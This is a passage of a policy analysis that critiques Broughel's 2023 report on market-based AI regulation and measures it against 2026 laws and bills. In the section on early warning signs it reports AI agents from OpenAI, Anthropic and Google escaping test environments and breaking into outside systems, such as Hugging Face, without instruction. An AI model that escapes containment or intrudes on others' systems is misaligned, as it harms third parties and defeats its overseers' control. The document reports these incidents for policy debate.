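### Malicious actors and the size of the added risk

Broughel's best argument against prevention is that it could leave dangerous people with the most advanced AI. A pause or ban would restrain well-intentioned companies but not rogue states, terrorists or hackers. He had made this case in a June 2023 column, *How Regulating AI Could Empower Bad Actors*. There he described firms such as Microsoft and Google as perhaps the best chance of an ethical AI industry and warned that others might be working in secret. In a later column, *Why Corporate Regulation Cannot Safeguard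 Against AI Existential Risks*, he called bad actors a more pressing threat than AI that escapes human control.

Suppose a hypothetical catastrophe has a 2 percent chance of happening and would cost 10,000, so the expected loss is 200. A preventive rule that costs 50 and halves the chance to 1 percent would reduce the expected loss to 100. Including the cost of the rule, the total is 150, which is 50 less than without it.

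If the rule also gives malicious actors an advantage that raises the chance of the same catastrophe by 1 percentage point, the total chance returns to 2 percent and the expected loss to 200. The rule still costs 50, so resilience is now better by 50. The two strategies are equal when the rule adds half a percentage point of risk, and policymakers can't use a default to determine whether a real rule adds more or less than that.

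Broughel doesn't estimate the added risk, which would vary by rule. A ban in only one country could help a rival state that has its own chips and researchers. A terrorist group is less likely to benefit, because training the most advanced systems takes enormous computing power. Broughel also mentions groups that want to steal advanced AI, but they would have less to steal if companies stopped building more powerful systems. The column is also in some tension with his report, where he opposes licensing partly because it would protect the largest companies from competition.

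### Whether the United States met its Kyoto target anyway

Broughel ends his discussion of Kyoto by claiming that the United States never joined the treaty but roughly met its target anyway, which would be a good example of resilience. His source is a 2013 post on *Watts Up With That?*, a blog sceptical of mainstream climate science.

Official data contradict the claim. The treaty would have required average US emissions in 2008 to 2012 to be 7 percent below their 1990 level. Emissions were lowest in 2012, when they were still 4.7 percent above the 1990 level, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's inventory published in 2014. The country missed the target by at least 11 percentage points. Emissions did not fall to 7 percent below the 1990 level until 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home.

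Emissions did fall after 2007 without the treaty, largely because of a recession and because power companies switched from coal to cheap gas. The switch to gas counts in Broughel's favor, since markets drove much of it.

### Pascal's mugging

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described Pascal's mugging in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a fantastic reward. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie. But however small he thinks the chance is that the mugger will keep his promise, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

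Broughel worries that some arguments about AI treat any cost as worth paying for the slightest reduction in the chance of extinction. If a life is worth $10 million, the 8 billion people alive today are worth $80 quadrillion, and cutting the chance of extinction by one in a billion is worth $80 million. Counting future generations could make that figure millions of times larger, and then almost any rule would pass a cost-benefit test.

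Broughel proposes relying less on the cost-benefit total and demanding evidence, first that the problem exists and then that the proposed solution would work. He expects this to resolve most muggings. Where it does not, he accepts that there may be good reasons to spend heavily.

This works well against a mugger, who has no evidence of either kind. It works less well against a new danger, because nobody can show empirically how often AI causes extinction, and that lack of data doesn't make the probability tiny. The legal scholar Daniel Farber (2022) explains in *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis* that the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe is often impossible to quantify, and that an analysis that leaves it out for that reason could be seriously skewed.

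Broughel also suggests comparing existential safety measures by cost-effectiveness, but that would not show whether any of them is worth buying.

### Economists who do the calculation

Several economists and philosophers have done the calculation with probabilities far larger than a mugger's. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, began with a simple model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). AI makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Society must decide how long to use it. In the model, it should continue as long as

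value of a year of life ÷ annual consumption < growth rate ÷ annual risk

The right-hand side is 10 percent divided by 1 percent, or 10. The left-hand side starts at about 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need for extra goods. How long society should use the AI depends heavily on how fast the left-hand side rises. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, society should use the AI for 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If the benefits of wealth level off faster, under another standard assumption, society should stop after four and a half years, with a risk of about 4 percent.

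Broughel cites this paper as a sign that research on AI regulation is "getting off on the wrong foot". That is odd, since in one version of its model, it is worth accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for the sake of growth.

Jones returned to the subject in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than annual GDP per person. He noted that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. He concluded that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk could be justified, even without giving weight to future generations.

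Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley reached a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They proposed measures against risks such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. They expected these measures to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk of existential catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill everyone in a country of 330 million people, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points would save 330,000 lives in expectation. Valued at $10 million each, those lives are worth $3.3 trillion, more than eight times the cost of the measures.

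The probabilities here are around one in a hundred or one in a thousand, comparable to risks that people insure against, and the benefits go to people alive today, so this is not Pascal's mugging. Broughel's second demand is harder to meet, because Jones's answer depends on how much each dollar spent reduces the risk, which nobody has measured, and Shulman and Thornley's figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. If the true figure were a tenth of that, their measures would cost more than they were worth. These calculations make a strong case for research into what works, but a weaker one for any particular rule.

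Broughel's most detailed criticism of this literature is of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman of MIT. In their model, society learns over time whether a powerful technology does serious damage, so it should adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up as the evidence improves. If the potential damage grows with the technology's productivity, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly.

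In a July 2023 column, *AI Economics Must Avoid The Ethical Mistakes Of Climate Economics*, Broughel criticised the foundation of the model, a framework that the mathematician Frank Ramsey developed in the 1920s. In a Ramsey model, a planner divides income between consumption and saving to maximise wellbeing over time, usually giving less weight to later years. Broughel thinks the framework is on "shaky scientific ground". He notes that economists also use it to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage from emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide, and he fears that AI economics, like climate economics, will serve a policy agenda chosen in advance.

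Such models depend heavily on assumptions that the modeller chooses. But Broughel says that the Ramsey framework underpins cost-benefit analysis, which is one of the methods he recommends to regulators, so his objection also applies to his own test. It does not apply to Jones's simple model, in which nobody saves and later years count as much as earlier ones. The case for gradual adoption does not depend on the Ramsey framework either. Waiting a year means losing a year of benefits, which is worthwhile if what people learn in the meantime is likely enough to save them from a mistake they could not undo.

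## Verdicts on actual proposals and the report's place in market-oriented AI policy

Broughel closes his report by judging the AI proposals of 2023, and he views the voluntary ones most favorably. He finds it encouraging that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had adopted their own principles, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, had published guidance on managing AI risk. He also welcomes the agreement the Biden administration announced in July 2023, in which leading AI companies promised, among other things, to test systems before releasing them. But he complains that nobody had said what the tests would involve or what would count as safe. This is a serious fault by the standard of his own second step, which requires a measurable outcome, but he criticizes it less harshly here than in proposals for binding rules.

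Broughel sees no need for a national AI commission. Existing agencies could already regulate much of AI, and he expects that a new commission would look for things to regulate because that would be its purpose. The six-month pause proposed in an open letter fails the first step of his framework, because the letter assumed that more computing power makes AI more dangerous and he saw little evidence for that. He also doubted that the signers meant it, since Elon Musk signed the letter and launched an AI company a few months later, though that criticism applies to Musk rather than to the pause itself.

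His verdict is weaker on an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. He calls the agency's record mixed and mentions Iran and North Korea. But his own method calls for comparing that record with what would have happened without the agency. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and nine have them today. The agency deserves only part of the credit, but these two cases do not show that it was a poor investment.

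He is more critical of sandboxes, schemes in which firms try out products under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. He points out that where there are no rules to relax, a sandbox only adds costs and limits what consumers can buy. He wants to reserve sandboxes for fields that governments already regulate heavily.

Broughel also thought the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, might drive leading companies out of Europe, particularly if it made them summarise the copyrighted material in their training data. That requirement has applied since August 2025, and there has been no exodus, although some companies have delayed launching products there.

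Broughel is most open to rules for the government itself. He suggests that the debate about regulation should perhaps start with governments' abuse of AI, and he cites other scholars' ideas for limiting predictive policing and facial recognition.

### Permission slips and sunset clauses

Broughel is most sceptical of any regime that requires a firm to get a "permission slip" from the government before entering the market. This covers AI licences, a new agency to issue them, and an approval process like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses for new drugs. He extends the same scepticism to audits in a single sentence.

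Broughel might accept such a regime, but its advocates would have to show a clear path to success, offer flexibility to small firms and open-source developers, and make repeal easy if something goes wrong. One way to make repeal easier is a sunset clause, which ends the regime on a set date unless legislators renew it. He would make renewal hard without strong evidence that the regime is working.

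A sunset clause is a good idea for most rules, but it is awkward for rules against rare disasters. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening each year without licences. Even if the licences did nothing, there would be a 90 percent chance of ten quiet years, so legislators would learn very little from a quiet decade about whether the licences worked. They would need to decide in advance on another sign of success, such as the number of dangerous flaws that reviewers found before release.

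### Regulatory capture and the evidence from occupational licensing

Broughel's main argument against licences is regulatory capture, in which firms influence a regulator's decisions to serve their own interests. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in 1971. Large firms have the most to gain from shaping a rule and can best afford to comply with it. If a licence cost $5 million, a company with annual revenue of $5 billion would spend 0.1 percent of it, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend half. Broughel suggests that some advocates of licensing may even want to block competition from open-source developers. He offers little evidence of that motive, less than he would accept from a regulator.

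Broughel's evidence on the effects of licensing comes mostly from occupations. Studies of licensed trades have often found less competition and little or no improvement in quality, but they concern workers rather than products such as AI systems. Someone who gets a bad haircut bears the harm and can choose another barber next time, whereas an AI system may harm people who never bought it. Customers' choice of seller can't protect those people, so a licence could do more good. An occupational licence also usually applies to everyone in the trade, while Sam Altman proposed AI licences only above a certain level of capability. That would exempt most small developers at first, though a threshold based on a fixed amount of computing power would cover more of them as chips got cheaper.

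Evidence on products would be more relevant, and some of it supports Broughel's argument. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that a 1962 law requiring proof that drugs work had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, though others have disputed how much of the fall the law caused. Aviation is a good example of regulatory capture. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. After the crashes, however, people usually called for stricter certification, and hardly anyone proposed letting aircraft fly without it.

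Companies can also use their influence to avoid rules, so a theory of capture that covers only overly strict rules is incomplete. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, heavy industry lobbying shaped today's state AI laws. California's SB 1047 would have required annual audits, broad incident reporting and a way to shut models down. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and a much narrower bill, SB 53, became law the next year. Some of the opposition came from people who shared Broughel's fears for start-ups and open-source developers.

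One can oppose licensing and still support a new agency. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) calls licensing impractical and anti-competitive, much as Broughel does, but still recommends a dedicated regulator to set and enforce standards.

### Waiting for early signs

Instead of a commission, Broughel proposed dealing with risks as they emerge. He admitted that this might not work for existential risks but presumed there would be "early signs of problems before an AI apocalypse occurs". He also expected credible risks to become easier to identify as artificial general intelligence got closer.

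Such signs have now appeared. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Anthropic then disclosed four incidents in which its model Claude had broken into other organisations' systems during exercises, and Google confirmed similar behaviour by its model Gemini. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier 2026) cites a report that the companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Many of these may be trivial, but they are hard to dismiss as a few anecdotes.

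Broughel has therefore been right so far that warnings would precede a catastrophe, but he didn't consider who would see them. OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German wiki and a coding platform in May, and Newsroom America reports that the company disclosed neither incident until outside researchers found them. OpenAI probably had no legal duty in the United States to disclose even the Hugging Face intrusion. A policy of waiting for early signs depends on having a reporting rule in place before they appear.

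LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI also told the European Union's AI Office about the intrusion. It warns that the European reporting duty has important limits too.

The incidents have also revived the idea of slowing down. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which Musk had launched in 2023, called for slower development of the most advanced AI. They had much better evidence of a problem than the signers of the 2023 letter did. MacCarthy and Beier explain that such companies keep going anyway because one that slows down alone may lose the race for good. Broughel's own definition of market failure includes collective action problems like this one. Still, a call to slow down is not yet a rule with a measurable outcome, and the leading companies might benefit from a slowdown that also held back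 their rivals.

### New law or existing law

People now disagree about whether the intrusion calls for new law or for enforcing existing law. Broughel would start with existing law. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, agrees, and thinks current cyber laws are probably sufficient, according to *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (Bolt, 2026). But Delangue has chosen not to sue OpenAI, citing a lack of resources, and has instead asked it for $100 million worth of computing power. If a company as prominent as Hugging Face lacks the resources to sue, smaller victims are unlikely to have them.

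The obvious criminal statute for hacks by AI agents is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which requires prosecutors to prove that a defendant knowingly or intentionally gained access without authorisation. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, interviewed lawyers who disagreed about whether it applies. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not charge such a case under the statute as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, thinks that after several incidents companies can no longer say they did not know what their agents might do.

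Civil law may reach further. State attorneys general are investigating under consumer protection laws, although legislators wrote those laws to deal with dishonest sellers. The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks one could plausibly claim that OpenAI was negligent in not using stronger containment and more monitoring. California sued the company on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). If the state wins, Broughel's case for relying on existing law will look much stronger.

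Even then, liability would leave a gap, because a court can make a company pay for harm that has been discovered but can do little about an incident nobody knows about. MacCarthy and Beier want new law to cover the development process, since the failures occurred in testing, before customers were involved. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, gives a warning closer to Broughel's, that self-serving hype about rogue AI pushes regulators towards the wrong fixes.

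### Four recent laws and bills under Broughel's criteria

Broughel wrote before any of the measures below existed, so the verdicts on them are this reference's own application of his criteria. Details of the New York and California laws come from *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Details of the Illinois audits come from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026), and details of the federal bill come from *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026).

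| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; registration is open | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
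| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to the other two, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
| MONITOR Act (US Senate) | Proposed, not law | Developers need government approval before releasing an advanced model |

All four now do fairly well on step 1. When California passed SB 53 in 2025, the case for it rested largely on predictions. The incidents of 2026 show that developers can lose control of their systems and harm outsiders, and do not always tell anyone.

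The state laws do worse on step 2 because their reporting rules do not fit the goal of early warning. According to Newsroom America, a "critical safety incident" must cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or involve deception that materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face probably did not qualify. The laws therefore require reports of disasters but exclude most of the near misses that could help prevent them. Legislators could fix this by lowering the threshold.

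SB 53 and the RAISE Act are close to Broughel's recommendations on step 3, since they rely mainly on disclosure and exempt small firms. California had also considered a stricter alternative, SB 1047. Nobody has published a full comparison of costs and benefits for step 4, but the costs are probably modest, since several of the largest developers published safety frameworks before any law required them. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company covered. Broughel feared a patchwork of state laws, but a developer can meet both states' reporting deadlines by following the shorter one.

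Broughel would be sceptical of Illinois's audits, but the argument for them is stronger than it was in 2023. OpenAI invited outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face intrusion, but OpenAI restricted their access, limited the length of the investigation and kept the final say over what they published. A legal requirement could give auditors more independence. The audits' usefulness will depend on what auditors must check, as New York City's experience with hiring software showed. There will be no results before 2028.

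Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a permission slip in Broughel's sense and does worst under his criteria. Approval before release would not by itself have prevented the July intrusion, which happened during testing. Schiff would have to show that government evaluators can reliably identify a dangerous model, and a sunset clause would help him meet Broughel's condition about repeal. The bill's best chance of passing Broughel's test is for its supporters to rely on his exception for likely catastrophes. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, also points out that any strict bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation.

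### Other writers on markets and AI

Broughel's views have much in common with those of Adam Thierer, whom he cites in nine of his 101 footnotes. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), an essay for the Technology Liberation Front, Thierer argued for "permissionless innovation", the principle that people may generally try new technologies without asking first. He argued that developers learn what goes wrong by trial and error, so rules that forbid them from trying a technology also keep them from finding its problems, and that regulators will miss problems nobody foresaw.

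Thierer's exception for serious harms is broader than Broughel's. He would allow the strictest controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". Broughel requires a harm to be likely, devastating and irreversible. Because Thierer's list uses "or", his exception would cover an improbable catastrophe if read literally, although he also wants critics to prove the risk with a proper analysis. Thierer thinks autonomous weapons already meet his test.

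Joshua Levine's *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation* (2025), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, applies similar reasoning to the states. State legislators introduced more than 600 AI bills in 2024, though fewer than 100 became law. Levine worries most about products that never appear because rules discourage their development. Unlike Broughel, he is enthusiastic about sandboxes and praises Utah for offering firms temporary relief from regulation. The two disagree less than it seems, because Utah's programme relaxes existing rules.

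Levine blames precautionary regulation for Europe's weak technology sector and notes that the seven largest American technology firms are worth 20 times as much as the seven largest European ones. This comparison can't isolate the effect of regulation. In *Regulating AI*, Furman also thinks European rules have slowed progress, but he lists America's deeper capital markets and immigration among the other causes of the gap.

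Jason Furman chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, so his agreement with Broughel suggests that much of the framework is ordinary economics rather than libertarian doctrine. Furman proposes six principles, including weighing benefits against risks, using existing specialist regulators and avoiding rules that protect incumbents. He also compares AI with humans instead of with perfection, a useful test that Broughel lacks. A driverless car that sometimes crashes may still be safer than the person it replaces. Furman also wants training, wage subsidies and more progressive taxes to deal with job losses, because he doubts that regulators can tell in advance which technologies will replace workers.

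| Author | Default | Main reason | Extreme risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broughel | Markets, unless evidence supports a rule | Opportunity cost and government failure | A separate procedure, with resilience as the default |
| Thierer | Permissionless innovation | Learning by trial and error | Strict controls for a broad list of grave harms |
| Levine | Restraint by states and cities | Products that regulation prevents | Not discussed |
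| Furman | Weighing costs and benefits | Net benefit and competition | Not discussed |

Broughel's procedure for existential risk has serious faults, but neither Levine nor Furman offers one. Their advice is easiest to follow for products like driverless cars and medical software, where regulators can count injuries.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026) share Broughel's interest in resilience. They expect AI to transform society at a pace that depends mostly on how fast people and organisations change, and they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against its risks. They want to build resilience by reforming institutions, whereas Broughel thinks it comes chiefly from markets and growing wealth. The Hugging Face intrusion supports their approach, because wealth did not get the May incidents reported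 and a better institution might have.

### The White House framework and the report's influence

Several of these ideas are now White House policy. In March 2026 the White House published its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a set of recommendations for legislation. It advised Congress to rely on existing agencies and industry standards rather than create a new federal body to write AI rules, much as Broughel had argued in 2023. The framework also asked Congress to override burdensome state AI laws, which would address his worry about a patchwork of state laws. It supported sandboxes, which he had doubts about.

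The resemblance does not show that Broughel's report influenced the White House. Thierer and others had made similar arguments for years, and Furman reached several of the same conclusions without listing Broughel among his references.

There is little direct evidence of the report's influence. The Competitive Enterprise Institute promoted it, and Gingrich 360 devoted a podcast episode to it in October 2023. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division has a copy on its website but does not explain why. Someone evidently thought the report relevant to competition policy, but its presence there does not show that any official used it.
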